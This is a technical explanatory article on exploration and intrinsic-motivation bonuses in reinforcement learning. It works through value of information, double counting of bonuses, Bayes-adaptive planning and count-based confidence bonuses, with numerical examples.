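# Exploration and intrinsic-motivation bonuses added to task reward

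## Task reward, exploration bonuses and instrumental value

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. The reward that defines the task is the extrinsic reward, or task reward (r_E). In many tasks the agent rarely receives this reward, so designers add a second one, the intrinsic reward, or bonus (r_I), which the agent computes from its own experience. The agent may earn the bonus for reaching unfamiliar places, encountering surprises, learning something, or gaining control over what happens next.

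Exploring is useful mostly because it leads to task reward later. If the agent's estimate of future task reward already includes that benefit, adding an exploration bonus counts it twice. But when the estimate leaves the benefit out, the agent may never reach the reward without the bonus.

### A maze with one distant reward

Around 1990, Sutton tested his programs in a maze of 6 by 9 cells in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*. One cell is the start, one is the goal, and some are barriers. In each cell the agent can move up, down, left or right, but a move into a barrier or the outer wall leaves it where it was. Every move earns a reward of 0 except a move into the goal, which earns 1 and returns the agent to the start. The agent knows none of this in advance.

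The general form of such a problem is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states (here the cells), a set of actions (the four moves), the probabilities T(s′|s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward function r_E(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means what happens next depends only on the current state and action.

A policy π is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the discounted sum of future rewards, which Yuan (2022), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, writes in the standard way:

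G_t = r_E(t+1) + γ r_E(t+2) + γ² r_E(t+3) + …

With γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and with γ close to 1 distant rewards count almost in full. The value of a state, V^π(s), is the return the agent can expect if it starts in s and follows π. The action value, Q^π(s, a), is the return it can expect if it starts in s, takes action a, and then follows π.

Each trip is an episode that ends at the goal, and γ = 0.9. Under the best policy, a cell k moves from the goal has value γ^(k−1), so a cell next to the goal has value 1 and a cell two moves away has value 0.9. The shortest route from the start takes 14 moves, so the start has value 0.9^13, or about 0.25.

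### Why random action rarely finds the reward

An agent that has never reached the goal has received only zero rewards, so its value estimates are all equal and give it no reason to prefer one action to another. *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes* (Strehl and Littman, 2008) describes the general difficulty, the exploration–exploitation dilemma, as a choice between acting to gain new information and acting on past experience to maximize reward. A common approach that needs little computation is to take the action with the highest estimated value most of the time and a random action occasionally. Before the first reward, no action has a higher estimate than the others, so the agent wanders at random.

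A random walk eventually reaches the goal in a maze of 54 cells, but it scales badly. In a straight corridor with a wall at one end and the goal n moves away, an agent that steps left or right with equal chance needs n(n + 1) moves on average, which is 210 for n = 14 and about 10,000 for n = 100. A wrong step in the corridor sets the agent back only one cell. If instead only one of four moves is right in each cell and any wrong move sends the agent back to the start, making 14 right moves in a row takes about 358 million moves on average.

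Q-learning, a standard method that estimates action values directly, reaches the correct values if the agent visits every pair of state and action infinitely often, as Yuan notes. This convergence guarantee doesn't limit how long the first useful visit may take. The agent also still needs to explore after one success. When Sutton opened a shortcut in a maze that his programs had already learned, only the program with an exploration bonus found it.

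### The composite reward

The usual remedy is to train the agent on a sum:

r = r_E + β r_I

The bonus coefficient β sets the weight of the bonus relative to the task reward. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, already used this sum with β equal to 1. At every step, his program added any external reward to a curiosity term and passed the total to Q-learning. Nothing else in the learning method has to change. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, bases the whole approach on the fact that the learning processes work the same way whether a reward signal is intrinsic or extrinsic.

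Suppose the bonus in the maze is 1 for the first entry into a cell and falls with each later entry. The agent now earns something on its first move, and a step into a new cell earns more than a step back into an old one. This makes the signal dense, because almost every move gives the agent information about where to go, long before any move reaches the goal. Bonuses also spread backwards through the learned values as task reward does, so a cell at the mouth of an unvisited passage gains value from the bonuses further in. Sutton deliberately had his program simulate untried actions in its model of the maze, so that the bonus for a distant action could draw the agent towards it.

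When a bonus is added to the task reward, the learned values are no longer values of the task. Barto and Şimşek, in *Intrinsic Motivation For Reinforcement Learning Systems*, warn that intrinsic rewards "effectively re-define the problem" for the agent, which may pursue them at the expense of its extrinsic goals. Even a small bonus can have this effect. If a spot beside the start gives a bonus of β r_I = 0.03 at every step forever, staying there has a return of 0.03/(1 − 0.9) = 0.3, while walking to the goal is worth only 0.25.

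### Four families of bonus

Lenat's 1976 program AM used heuristic definitions of what is interesting to guide its search, and Barto counts it as an early analog of intrinsic motivation in a machine. The idea then took several forms in reinforcement learning.

Count-based bonuses give the agent extra reward for states and actions it has seldom tried. Sutton's exploration bonus grows with the time since the agent last tried an action. Strehl and Littman used a bonus that shrinks as the number of tries grows, and proved that an agent using it learns efficiently.

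Prediction-error bonuses reward an agent for surprise. The agent trains a model to predict its next observation, and the bonus is the size of the model's error. Schmidhuber's first version appeared in *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (1991). The "boredom" in the title is the loss of this reward as the model improves and its errors disappear.

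Information-gain bonuses reward the agent for what it learns, so it gets no bonus for a surprise that doesn't improve its model. Schmidhuber used this approach in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, where the curiosity term is the change in the estimated reliability of the model's predictions.

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent's actions can influence what it later observes. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in *Empowerment* (2005) and defined it as the capacity of the communication channel from the agent's actions to its own sensors.

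By Yuan's account the most popular and effective bonuses are those for novel states and those for prediction error.

### Terminal and instrumental value

Something has terminal value for an agent if the agent values it regardless of its consequences, and instrumental value if the agent values it only for its consequences. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Yudkowsky gives the example of a sister with pneumonia, whose survival has utility 1 and whose death has utility 0. She survives with probability 0.9 if given penicillin and 0.3 if not, so these are also the expected utilities of giving and withholding the drug. Penicillin isn't in the utility function. It has value only because it raises her chance of survival, and it would lose that value if it turned out to cause pneumonia.

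Yudkowsky also describes a mistake that people make about such systems, which is to suppose that an agent will neglect a means unless it values the means for its own sake. Drivers open car doors without having any terminal value for opening car doors. (They also don't stand in the street opening them all day, as someone who did have that value might.)

In an MDP the reward function plays the part of terminal value, and instrumental value enters through the value function. For the best policy, value obeys a recursion that bears the name of Richard Bellman:

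V*(s) = max over a of E[ r_E(s, a) + γ V*(s′) ]

The term r_E(s, a) is the task reward for the move itself, and γV*(s′) is the discounted value of the state the move leads to. In the maze, every move except the last has a reward of 0, so the start cell's value of 0.25 is entirely instrumental.

The agent can learn these numbers from experience. After each move from s to s′, it shifts its estimate for s towards r_E + γV(s′), so value spreads back from the goal one cell at a time. In Sutton's maze, the agent learns only the final move from its first trip to the goal. If it learns from real moves alone, each further trip adds one more step to the route it knows. Another version of the program also learned from 100 simulated moves in its learned model for every real one. By the end of its second trip, the route it had learned reached almost back to the start, and by the fourth trip it generally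 followed the shortest path.

Once such estimates exist, a rise in predicted return acts as a reward. Barto gives the example of TD-Gammon, a backgammon program. A good early move may bring a reward only when the program wins the game, but the learned value function in effect rewards the move as soon as the program makes it.

Suppose an agent must pass through a certain doorway to reach the goal. Once value has spread back from the goal to the doorway, the doorway needs no reward of its own, because its estimated value already includes its usefulness. Before the agent first reaches the goal, however, every estimate is 0, so there is no value to spread back. Whether the estimates also include the value of gaining information, as distinct from the value of being in a particular place, depends on what the agent takes into account when it plans.

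Psychologists had a version of this dispute in the middle of the twentieth century. Clark Hull held that all behaviour serves primary needs such as hunger and thirst, either directly or through learned association with them. This theory did not explain exploration well. Hungry rats would sometimes explore an unfamiliar space before eating, and they crossed electrified grids to reach one. Harry Harlow's rhesus monkeys worked for hours at mechanical puzzles without reward, and his 1950 study of them introduced the term "intrinsic motivation". According to Barto, psychologists agreed that exploring helps an animal survive, but disagreed about whether it attracts an animal because it has led to food before or because the attraction is inborn. Most came to think it inborn, because children explore too soon after birth to have learned the connection, and because a learned reward loses its force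 unless the primary reward keeps following it, whereas the appeal of exploring persists.

Barto's explanation is evolutionary. Exploration contributes to reproductive success through a long and uncertain chain of causes, and natural selection can build in a reward for behaviour even if an animal might never connect that behaviour to its benefits within its lifetime. A designer who adds r_I to an agent does something similar but, unlike natural selection, can examine how well this particular agent predicts its own future reward.

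### What a bonus is for

Designers use intrinsic reward for at least three purposes, and the formula alone doesn't reveal which.

One purpose of an exploration bonus is to give the agent temporary help in finding task reward. Sutton and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, advise that a goal should specify what the designer wants to achieve, not how to achieve it. A designer who rewards exploration knowingly departs from that advice, which makes sense only while the agent can't work out for itself how to reach the goal. Barto and Şimşek therefore propose making intrinsic rewards transient, so that the problem eventually reverts to the one the designer specified. In Sutton's experiments, a permanent bonus slightly lowered the rate at which the program earned task reward while the maze stayed the same, because the program kept going back to test inferior moves.

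A bonus can also replace the task reward when nobody has written one. Klyubin and colleagues proposed empowerment as a fairly universal alternative to utility functions that designers must otherwise invent and adjust for each case. Barto and Şimşek describe an intermediate approach, in which the agent first learns reusable skills from intrinsic reward alone in a developmental phase, then uses task reward alone in a mature phase. Performance on one task is a poor measure of such an agent, and Barto argues for judging it over a collection of tasks.

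Sometimes the designer wants the same thing the bonus measures, as when a robot maps a cave for an operator who wants the map. Schmidhuber defined curiosity as the desire to improve a model of the environment, and in his experiment he judged the agent by its model's errors, without a task score. Barto doubts that prediction could be the whole point of intrinsic motivation, because he thinks prediction is useful only for the control it makes possible. He grants that Schmidhuber would put it the other way round, and he leaves the disagreement open.

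How to judge the same behaviour depends on which of these purposes the bonus serves. An agent that keeps exploring when it could be collecting task reward is doing well if the aim was to map the environment, and badly if exploration was meant to help it find the reward. Double counting is a fault only in a bonus meant to help with the task. If there is no task reward, the bonus has nothing to duplicate. If the designer wants knowledge for its own sake, it should be rewarded in addition to any task reward it brings. But where r_E alone defines success and r_I is there to help the agent obtain it, whether the bonus double counts depends on how much of the benefit of exploring the agent's value estimates already include.

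## When a bonus pays twice for the same value

A bonus counts a benefit twice when the agent's estimate of task return already includes that benefit. A bonus that starts as a necessary correction can therefore become redundant as the agent learns to include the benefit in its estimate.

Let Q̂(a) be the agent's estimate of the task return from action a, and Q*(a) the return it would get on average by taking a and acting well afterwards. The agent takes the action with the highest sum of Q̂(a) and the bonus β r_I(a). Suppose action a brings a later benefit worth x. If Q̂(a) leaves x out, a bonus of x brings the total up to Q*(a). If Q̂(a) already includes x, the same bonus counts it twice, so the total is Q*(a) + x and the agent will give up as much as x of task return to take that action.

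Some bonuses reward things that bring no later benefit, such as learning a fact that can't affect any decision. Then x is 0, so the bonus doesn't count any value twice, but the agent still gives up task return to collect it.

### A ten-step example

An agent must choose one of two options, called arms, and keep to it for 10 steps. The safe arm gives a reward of 0.6 per step. The unknown arm gives either 1 at every step or 0 at every step, with equal probability. Before choosing, the agent may run a test that reveals the unknown arm's reward, for a penalty of c. The test takes no time, and rewards are not discounted (γ = 1).

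Without the test, the agent takes the safe arm, which returns 6, because the unknown arm returns only 5 on average. With the test, it finds a good arm half the time and gets 10, and otherwise it takes the safe arm and gets 6. Its average return is 8, or 8 − c after subtracting c for the test. The value of information is the gain in expected task return from knowing something before acting, which here is 8 − 6 = 2.

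A planner that looks ahead compares 8 − c, the task reward if it tests, with 6, the task reward if it doesn't, so it tests when c is below 2. If the designer adds a bonus of 2 for testing, the planner compares 10 − c with 6 and tests when c is below 4. At c = 3, it gives up 3 units of reward for information worth 2 and earns a task reward of 5 instead of 6.

An agent might instead evaluate every plan as if its beliefs would never change. Its best plan at present is the safe arm, which returns 6, and it expects to choose that arm after testing too. It therefore values testing at 6 − c and declines for any positive c. The bonus of 2 raises that value to 8 − c, which is correct, so the agent tests exactly when it should.

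| Cost of the test | Planner | Planner with bonus | Fixed-belief agent | Fixed-belief agent with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1 | tests, earns 7 | tests, earns 7 | declines, earns 6 | tests, earns 7 |
| c = 3 | declines, earns 6 | tests, earns 5 | declines, earns 6 | declines, earns 6 |
| c = 5 | declines, earns 6 | declines, earns 6 | declines, earns 6 | declines, earns 6 |

The duplicate bonus does no harm at c = 1, because the planner would have tested anyway, or at c = 5, because even the inflated value is too low to justify testing. It does harm only when c is between 2 and 4. The loss is then c − 2, which never exceeds the bonus as long as the agent can collect it only once.

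The figure of 2 also depends on the rule that the agent cannot switch arms. If it could switch after any step, a planner would try the unknown arm first. Half the time the arm would be good and the planner would earn 10. Otherwise it would lose one step and earn 0.6 on each of the other nine, for a total of 5.4. The average is 7.7, so the test would be worth only 0.3. A bonus of 2 would then be far more than the test is worth, because the planner could get the same information by trying the arm for one step.

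A bonus can reward worthless information. If the unknown arm gives a reward of 0.5 or 0 instead of 1 or 0, the test still removes exactly one bit of uncertainty, but the agent takes the safe arm whatever the result. With a bonus of 2, both agents would now give up as much as 2 in task reward to run the test, though neither can use the result.

A designer can find out which case applies by making a comparison. Take the agent's estimate of task return for the informative action, and then its estimate for the same action with the result hidden. The planner puts the test at 8 − c, and at 6 − c if it will never see the result. The fixed-belief agent puts both at 6 − c. The difference is 2 for the planner and 0 for the fixed-belief agent, and it measures how much of the information's value the agent already counts. A bonus should supply only the rest. (The comparison needs an estimate of task return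 that has no bonuses mixed into it, which an agent trained on the sum alone doesn't have.)

### Planning over what the agent will learn

An ordinary MDP cannot represent the planner's reasoning, because its transition probabilities and rewards are fixed and its states record only where the agent is. The Bayes-adaptive MDP, an idea that dates back to Richard Bellman and Robert Kalaba in 1959, represents it by including the agent's knowledge in the state.

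The agent starts with a prior p(M), a probability for each MDP it might be facing. As it acts, it accumulates a history h, the sequence of all states, actions and rewards so far, and it updates the prior by Bayes' rule:

p(M|h) ∝ p(h|M) p(M)

A state of the Bayes-adaptive MDP is a pair (s, h) of the physical state and the history. The reward for an action is the average of r_E(s, a) over the MDPs that remain possible, weighted by p(M|h), and the transition probabilities are averages of the same kind. The Bellman recursion becomes

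V*(s, h) = max over a of E[ r_E(s, a) + γ V*(s′, h′) ]

This recursion differs from the ordinary one only in including the history. The value of the next state depends on the information the agent will have when it gets there, so an action that provides useful information gains value without any bonus. A policy for this larger problem assigns an action to every possible history, which makes it a complete learning algorithm. The best such policy is called Bayes-optimal.

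In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) consider a caterpillar that hatches on a weed. Eating there gives a reward of 21 per step. A nearby bush gives 150 per step with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, and moving between the two plants subtracts 5 from the reward. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, staying on the weed forever is worth 21/0.05 = 420.

Suppose the caterpillar goes to look instead. If it finds food, it stays, which is worth 150/0.05 = 3,000 from the first bite. If it finds none, it goes back, which is worth about 374. The weighted average is 637. Discounting this by one step and subtracting 5 for the trip makes exploring worth 0.95 × 637 − 5 = 600. The Bayes-optimal caterpillar therefore explores, even though it has a 90% chance of finding nothing.

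A fixed-belief caterpillar with the same prior stays on the weed, which it values at 420. It values moving to the bush and staying there at 280, because it assumes the average yield of 15 a step and doesn't allow for going back if the bush is empty. It therefore never finds out whether the bush is empty, and forgoes 180 on average.

But a Bayes-optimal agent doesn't always explore. With γ = 0.8, the same calculation gives 105 for staying and about 100.5 for looking, so the best plan is to stay, even though the agent will never learn whether the bush was better. An agent that fails to find the best policy for its actual environment may therefore not have made a mistake, and it may not need a bonus.

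### Value of information and value of opportunity

Lidayan and colleagues split the value of a pair (s, h) into two parts. Write h₀ for the initial history, before the agent has learned anything. The value of opportunity is what the physical state would be worth to an agent that had learned nothing yet:

V_O(s, h) = V*(s, h₀)

The value of information is the difference that the accumulated history makes:

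V_I(s, h) = V*(s, h) − V*(s, h₀)

The two add up to V*(s, h) by construction. In the ten-step example, when the agent must commit to an arm, it can expect 6 under its initial beliefs. A good test result raises this to 10 and a bad one leaves it at 6, so the value of information is 4 or 0, which averages to the 2 found earlier.

Despite the names, the value of opportunity includes the benefit of future learning, because V*(s, h₀) is the value to an agent that will go on learning. When the caterpillar hatches, it has no history, so its value of information is 0 and the whole 600 counts as opportunity, including the 180 that comes from what it is about to find out. An agent that estimated its opportunities this way would already include the benefit of exploring, so a bonus for exploring would count that benefit twice.

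### Bonuses as corrections

Most agents estimate V* badly, and Lidayan and colleagues explain the usefulness of bonuses by the errors they offset. Their starting point is a formula for regret, the amount by which an agent's expected return falls short of the Bayes-optimal one. If the agent always takes the action a_t that its estimates rank highest, then

regret = E[ Σ γ^t ( V*(s_t, h_t) − Q*(s_t, h_t, a_t) ) ]

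Each term is the true value lost by taking the action chosen at that step. The agent's estimates affect this loss only through its choice of action, so an error that doesn't change the choice causes no loss, as with the duplicate bonus at c = 1. A bonus helps or hurts depending on whether it moves the agent to actions with a higher or lower Q*.

Many bonuses add a value of information that would otherwise be missing. Lidayan and colleagues put count-based bonuses, prediction error and information gain in this group, and say these bonuses are popular because common learning algorithms don't account for the value of what they will learn.

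Other bonuses correct an agent's mistaken estimate of the value of opportunity. An agent in a maze whose estimates all start at 0 undervalues the cells near the goal. A designer who can see the goal on a map can correct this by rewarding the agent for getting closer. An agent can also overvalue places, such as the edge of an icy cliff before its first fall, and a penalty can correct that. Empowerment can be placed in both groups, because it encourages an agent to try different actions and steers it away from states where its actions would stop having predictable effects.

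On this account, a bonus that double counts adjusts an estimate that was already correct. To be a good correction, a bonus has to match the gap in the estimate, but most bonuses measure something else, such as the number of visits or the size of an error, and match the gap only in suitable environments. Information gain, for instance, guides the agent well when everything it can learn about the environment helps with the task, but distracts it when much of that knowledge doesn't help. Lidayan and colleagues also prove which bonuses can't change the best policy, whatever their size, but those results concern the form of the bonus and hold even when it corrects nothing.

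### When the agent can collect the bonus repeatedly

In the ten-step example, the planner could collect the duplicate bonus only once and lost at most 2. A bonus that the agent can collect at every step is more dangerous. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows how much more dangerous with a three-state example.

The reward is 0 in the common state, −1 at the instrumental goal and a large number M at the terminal goal. The agent can stay or move. A move from the common state succeeds with a small probability ε at each step, so leaving takes a long time. A move from the instrumental goal leads to the terminal goal, and from there the agent returns to the common state. The designer wants the highest average reward per step.

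With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, a full circuit lasts 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state. It earns 100 − 1 = 99, or about 0.97 a step, which is the best possible. The worst is −1 a step, which the agent gets by going to the instrumental goal and staying there.

A designer might reasonably reward the instrumental goal with M/20 = 5 instead of −1, because it leads to the terminal goal. The agent would then earn 105 per 102-step circuit, or about 1.03 per step, but 5 per step by staying at the instrumental goal. It would therefore stay there and get the worst possible result under the true reward.

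Marklund and colleagues call this conflation, meaning a reward function that mixes the reward of a state with its value. In the notation used here, r_E is the true reward and r̂ the one the agent maximizes. Let V* be the value of each state under the best policy. Since there is no discounting, V* adds up the amounts by which later rewards exceed the long-run average. Then r̂ conflates reward and value to degree d, with d greater than 0 and at most 1, if there are constants m > 0 and k such that

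m r̂ + k = (1 − d) r_E + d V*

The constants allow a reward to be rescaled or shifted by a fixed amount, since neither change affects which policy has the highest average. At d = 1, the agent treats value itself as reward.

The paper's first theorem concerns this three-state example. If r̂'s degree of conflation stays at or above some fixed positive minimum, however small, for every M and ε, then for large enough M and small enough ε, every policy that maximizes the average of r̂ has a true average reward of −1. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, a calculation from the definition puts the threshold for this failure at d ≈ 0.02, where the reward function is still 98% correct.

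Exploration bonuses are only one source of the misspecified rewards that the paper studies. It is mainly about rewards inferred from human choices. People choose what they expect to turn out well, so their choices reflect value, but a common method of reward learning treats them as reports of immediate reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that if the data compare single moves and connect all the states, this method recovers V* up to a constant, which is conflation of degree 1. They connect the result with an agent that Ibarz and colleagues trained in 2018 on a learned reward for the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there.

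What carries over to bonuses is the case in which r_I pays for being in a useful place. In the extreme case r_I equals V*, and the agent maximizes r_E + βV*. Dividing by 1 + β gives the formula above with

d = β / (1 + β)

This counts the same value twice, because an agent that maximizes long-run reward already takes the value of each state into account. In the example with M = 100, a β of about 0.021 is enough to keep the agent at the instrumental goal, where it collects a bonus of roughly 2 per step, even though a reward of 100 is one move away.

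The theorem covers only this one environment, and its assumptions limit how far it applies to exploration bonuses. It assumes a reward that stays the same however often the agent returns, but many exploration bonuses fade with repeated visits. It also assumes that the agent maximizes its long-run average reward. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a net reward of 1 per step forever is worth only 10, so the agent would move on and take the 100.

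Marklund and colleagues suggest that other environments are sensitive in the same way when high-reward states are hard to revisit and some states with high value but well-below-average reward are easy to occupy. They leave a general theorem for later work and expect their exact definition of conflation to be too strict for real settings. Still, many tasks in which a designer would want a bonus have both features, because a reward that is hard to reach once is often hard to reach again.

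### A duplicate that changes nothing

Rewarding the same value twice is harmless if the bonus never favours a policy that the task reward ranks lower. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen prove this for a memory task in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (preprint, August 2026). The agent sees k symbols, one at a time, and must then reproduce them in reverse order. The first mistake ends the episode. During recall, the agent sees the same blank observation at every step.

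Their "bonus redundancy" proposition states that for every β ≥ 0, the best policies for r_E + β r_I are exactly the best policies for r_E. It rests on these assumptions:

- Observations arrive on a fixed schedule, and the agent can affect them only by ending the episode.
- The episode ends at the first error or on completion.
- The bonus is never negative, and depends only on the observations so far in the episode.
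- The task pays 1/k for each correct symbol as it comes. If it instead pays the whole amount at the end, the discount must satisfy γ > (k − 1)/k.

The proof compares two runs on the same sequence, one with more correct symbols than the other. The agent observes the same things in both runs up to the first mistake in the shorter one. The longer run then adds observations whose bonuses are zero or positive, so its total bonus is at least as large. Its task return is strictly larger. Therefore, no weighting of the two rewards can make an early mistake worthwhile.

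The condition on γ is needed because, when the reward comes at the end, each additional correct symbol also delays it by a step. Going from τ to τ + 1 correct symbols is worthwhile only if γ(τ + 1) > τ. This is hardest to satisfy for the last symbol, so for k = 10, γ must exceed 0.9.

In effect, the bonus rewards the agent for lasting longer, which the task reward already does. The proposition concerns which policies are best, not whether training finds them as fast with the bonus as without it. In the experiments, the bonus made little difference. Malegaonkar and colleagues trained six network designs on sequences of 10 symbols with each of two bonuses, and no success rate changed by more than 0.08.

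In a second task from the same work, the agent does control what it sees. An invisible path leads across a grid to a visible goal, and a step off the path sends the agent back to the start. The path stays the same within an episode, so the agent can find it by trial and error if it remembers what it has tried. One of the bonuses, E3B, rewards observations unlike those earlier in the episode. The researchers ran it under several task rewards. The averages below cover the five designs that have a memory.

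| Task reward | Success without bonus | Success with E3B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for reaching the goal | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| 0.1 for each step of progress along the path | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| A small amount for re-entering familiar cells | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The bonus more than doubled success when the task reward gave no guidance along the way, but lowered it when the task reward already trained the agent to follow and remember the path. Frequent task reward alone did not make the bonus redundant. The bonus still helped when the agent was rewarded for familiar cells, even though those rewards came as often as the rewards for progress.

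The test for double counting predicts this pattern, although the experiment didn't measure the agents' value estimates. The last column suggests a simpler explanation, that E3B largely determined what the agents did. With the bonus, they reached nearly the same success rate under all three task rewards. The other bonus, NovelD, was much smaller per step and slightly raised average success under the progress reward, from 0.49 to 0.51, so a redundant bonus isn't always harmful.

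### Agents that are never Bayes-optimal

Even if all of this is right, it may not matter in practice. Solving a Bayes-adaptive MDP exactly is infeasible for all but tiny problems, because the number of possible histories grows too fast. Lidayan and colleagues model the usual methods, including Q-learning and those that adjust a policy directly, as certainty-equivalent. At each step, such an agent picks the policy that looks best under its current beliefs and assumes it will keep following that policy, like the fixed-belief agent in the ten-step example. If real agents work this way, their estimates leave out the value of information, so a bonus that supplies it doesn't count it twice.

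The objection is right for an agent at the start of training. It can hold even for an agent that plans perfectly, if its prior is wrong. Suppose the planner in the ten-step example believes that the unknown arm is good with probability 0.1, when the true probability is 0.5. It expects 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4 from a free test, so it values the information at 0.4 instead of 2, and a bonus of 1.6 would correct the error.

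The objection weakens once the agent has experience to learn from. If a plain Q-learning agent faces the ten-step choice repeatedly, with a newly drawn unknown arm each time and the test result as part of its state, it learns that choosing well brings 10 after a good result and 6 after a bad one. Its estimate of the value of testing then settles at the average, 8 − c. This includes the full value of the information, even though the agent has no prior and has never planned over a history. The agent may have needed a bonus to test at all in the first episodes. But if the designer leaves the bonus of 2 in place and c is 3, the agent keeps testing and earns 5 per episode when it could earn 6 by not testing.

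Whether an agent's value estimates can include the benefit of learning depends on where it stores what it learns. They can include it when the agent learns within an episode and its state or memory records the result, because its later actions respond to what it learned and the returns reflect this. This applies to the agents on the invisible path, since finding out where the path runs helps them later in the same episode. It also applies to agents in meta-reinforcement learning, where an outer training process adjusts a learning algorithm over many tasks so that it collects more reward while it learns. But a certainty-equivalent agent doesn't foresee learning that changes its estimates from one episode to the next, so the objection still applies to that kind of learning.

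A permanent bonus can cause needless testing even when the agent's estimates leave out the value of testing, so that nothing is counted twice. Suppose the unknown arm is the same in every episode. The bonus supplies the missing value for the first test, but that test resolves the uncertainty, and any further test is worth 0. With a bonus of 2, the agent will still test in every episode if c is below 2.

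A bonus for reaching the doorway on the way to the goal makes up for value missing from the agent's estimates only until the goal's value has spread back to the doorway. After that, the bonus counts the same benefit twice. This happens even if the agent isn't Bayes-optimal, because it doesn't depend on the agent reasoning about information. Strehl and Littman's bonus shrinks as the number of tries grows, so it doesn't stay at the full rate forever, but it may shrink faster or more slowly than the gap in the agent's estimates closes.

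## Count-based and uncertainty bonuses

How fast a bonus should shrink depends on what it represents. In the best-developed theory, it represents the margin of error in the agent's estimate of an action's value. After a few tries, bad luck may have made that estimate too low, so the agent adds the margin to the estimate and keeps trying the action until the margin is small.

### Optimism under uncertainty

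Suppose an agent faces several slot-machine arms with unknown average payoffs. Strehl and Littman start from a strategy for this problem called interval estimation. For each arm, the agent computes the average payoff so far and a confidence interval around it, a range that contains the true average with high probability. It then pulls the arm whose interval has the highest upper bound. Researchers call this optimism in the face of uncertainty because the agent treats every arm as if it were as good as the data allow.

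If the margin of uncertainty around an arm's average reward is 1/√N after N pulls, an arm that has averaged 0.6 over 100 pulls might be as good as 0.7, and one that has averaged 0.5 over 4 pulls might be as good as 1. The agent pulls the second arm because its upper limit is higher, despite its lower average. If that average stays at 0.5, the arm's upper limit falls to 0.7 after 25 pulls in total, and from then on the first arm gets most of the pulls.

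If the chosen arm has a narrow interval, its true average can't be far below the best arm's. If the interval is wide, the agent may have chosen badly, but it learns something from the pull.

Strehl and Littman's algorithm MBIE-EB (model-based interval estimation with exploration bonus) applies the idea to MDPs. The agent builds a model from its own experience and solves these equations for the action values:

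Q̃(s, a) = r̂_E(s, a) + γ Σ T̂(s′|s, a) max over a′ of Q̃(s′, a′) + β/√N(s, a)

The sum runs over next states s′. N(s, a) is the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s, r̂_E is the average task reward it received for doing so, and T̂ is the share of those tries that led to each s′. An untried action has no average, so its value starts at the highest possible return, which is 1/(1 − γ) when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

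### What β/√N measures

The proof that MBIE-EB works shows what the bonus stands for. Each time the agent takes action a in state s, the reward it receives plus γV* of the next state is one sample of the action's true value. (The agent doesn't know V*, but the proof can use it.) These samples have mean Q*(s, a) and lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, the average of k samples falls short of Q* by β/√k or more with probability at most

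exp(−2β²(1 − γ)²)

Strehl and Littman set

β = (1/(1 − γ)) √(½ ln(2|S||A|m/δ))

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, m is the most tries of each action that the model uses, and δ is the risk of failure the designer accepts. The probability above then equals δ/(2|S||A|m). Adding it up over all states, actions and counts gives at most δ/2, so with probability at least 1 − δ/2, Q̃ never falls below Q*. The bonus is the upper half of a confidence interval, and it covers errors in the estimated rewards and the estimated transitions together.

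The guarantee follows from this optimism. The agent expects at least the best possible return. Its plan either earns nearly as much as it expects or has a fair chance of reaching an action tried fewer than m times. The second outcome can happen only a limited number of times before the agent has tried everything often enough. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's policy is within ε of the best task return from its current state on all but a limited number of steps. That number grows only polynomially with |S|, |A|, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1 − γ). Algorithms with this property are called PAC-MDP, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".

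The guarantee allows the bad steps to come at any time and doesn't require the agent to detect when it has finished learning. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the limit on the number of bad steps is |S|²|A|/(ε³(1 − γ)⁶). For a maze of 54 cells with four moves, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, this is about 12 trillion.

The β in the proof is also too large for practical use. One of Strehl and Littman's tests, RiverSwim, has six states in a row. The agent earns 5 for swimming left at the left end and 10,000 for swimming right at the right end. Swimming left, with the current, always works, but swimming right usually leaves the agent where it was. With γ = 0.95, m = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives a β of about 50 times the largest reward. The best setting over 5,000 steps was 0.4 times the largest reward, which is far too small for the proof to apply. Rao and Whiteson, who propose a competing algorithm,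 complain that the MBIE approach needs careful tuning.

### The Bayesian Exploration Bonus

MBIE-EB protects the agent against underestimating an action. Kolter and Ng (2009), in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, use a bonus to imitate an agent that plans to learn. Their agent has a prior over the possible transition probabilities, which acts like a set of extra observations, and N(s, a) includes these. At each step it plans with the average model under its current beliefs:

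Ṽ(s, h) = max over a of E[ r_E(s, a) + β/(1 + N(s, a)) + γ Ṽ(s′, h) ]

Kolter and Ng write this recursion for a fixed horizon of H steps without discounting, and note that their results extend to the discounted case. Apart from the bonus, it differs from the Bayes-adaptive recursion only in the value used for the next state. The Bayes-adaptive planner updates the history to h′ and uses V*(s′, h′), while this agent keeps h. Like the fixed-belief agent, it therefore leaves out the value of information.

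The bonus makes up for leaving out belief updates. When the agent has seen N results of an action, one more can shift the predicted probabilities of the next states by at most 2/(1 + N) in total, which limits the extra reward the agent could earn by updating its beliefs. Kolter and Ng prove that with β = 2H² the bonus is large enough to cover that extra reward, so Ṽ is never below the value of the Bayes-optimal policy.

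If the planner used h′ instead, the bonus would count the benefit of learning twice. For the caterpillar with γ = 0.8, staying on the weed was worth 4.5 more than looking at the bush, so a bonus above 4.5 for looking would send it to the bush and leave it 4.5 worse off on average.

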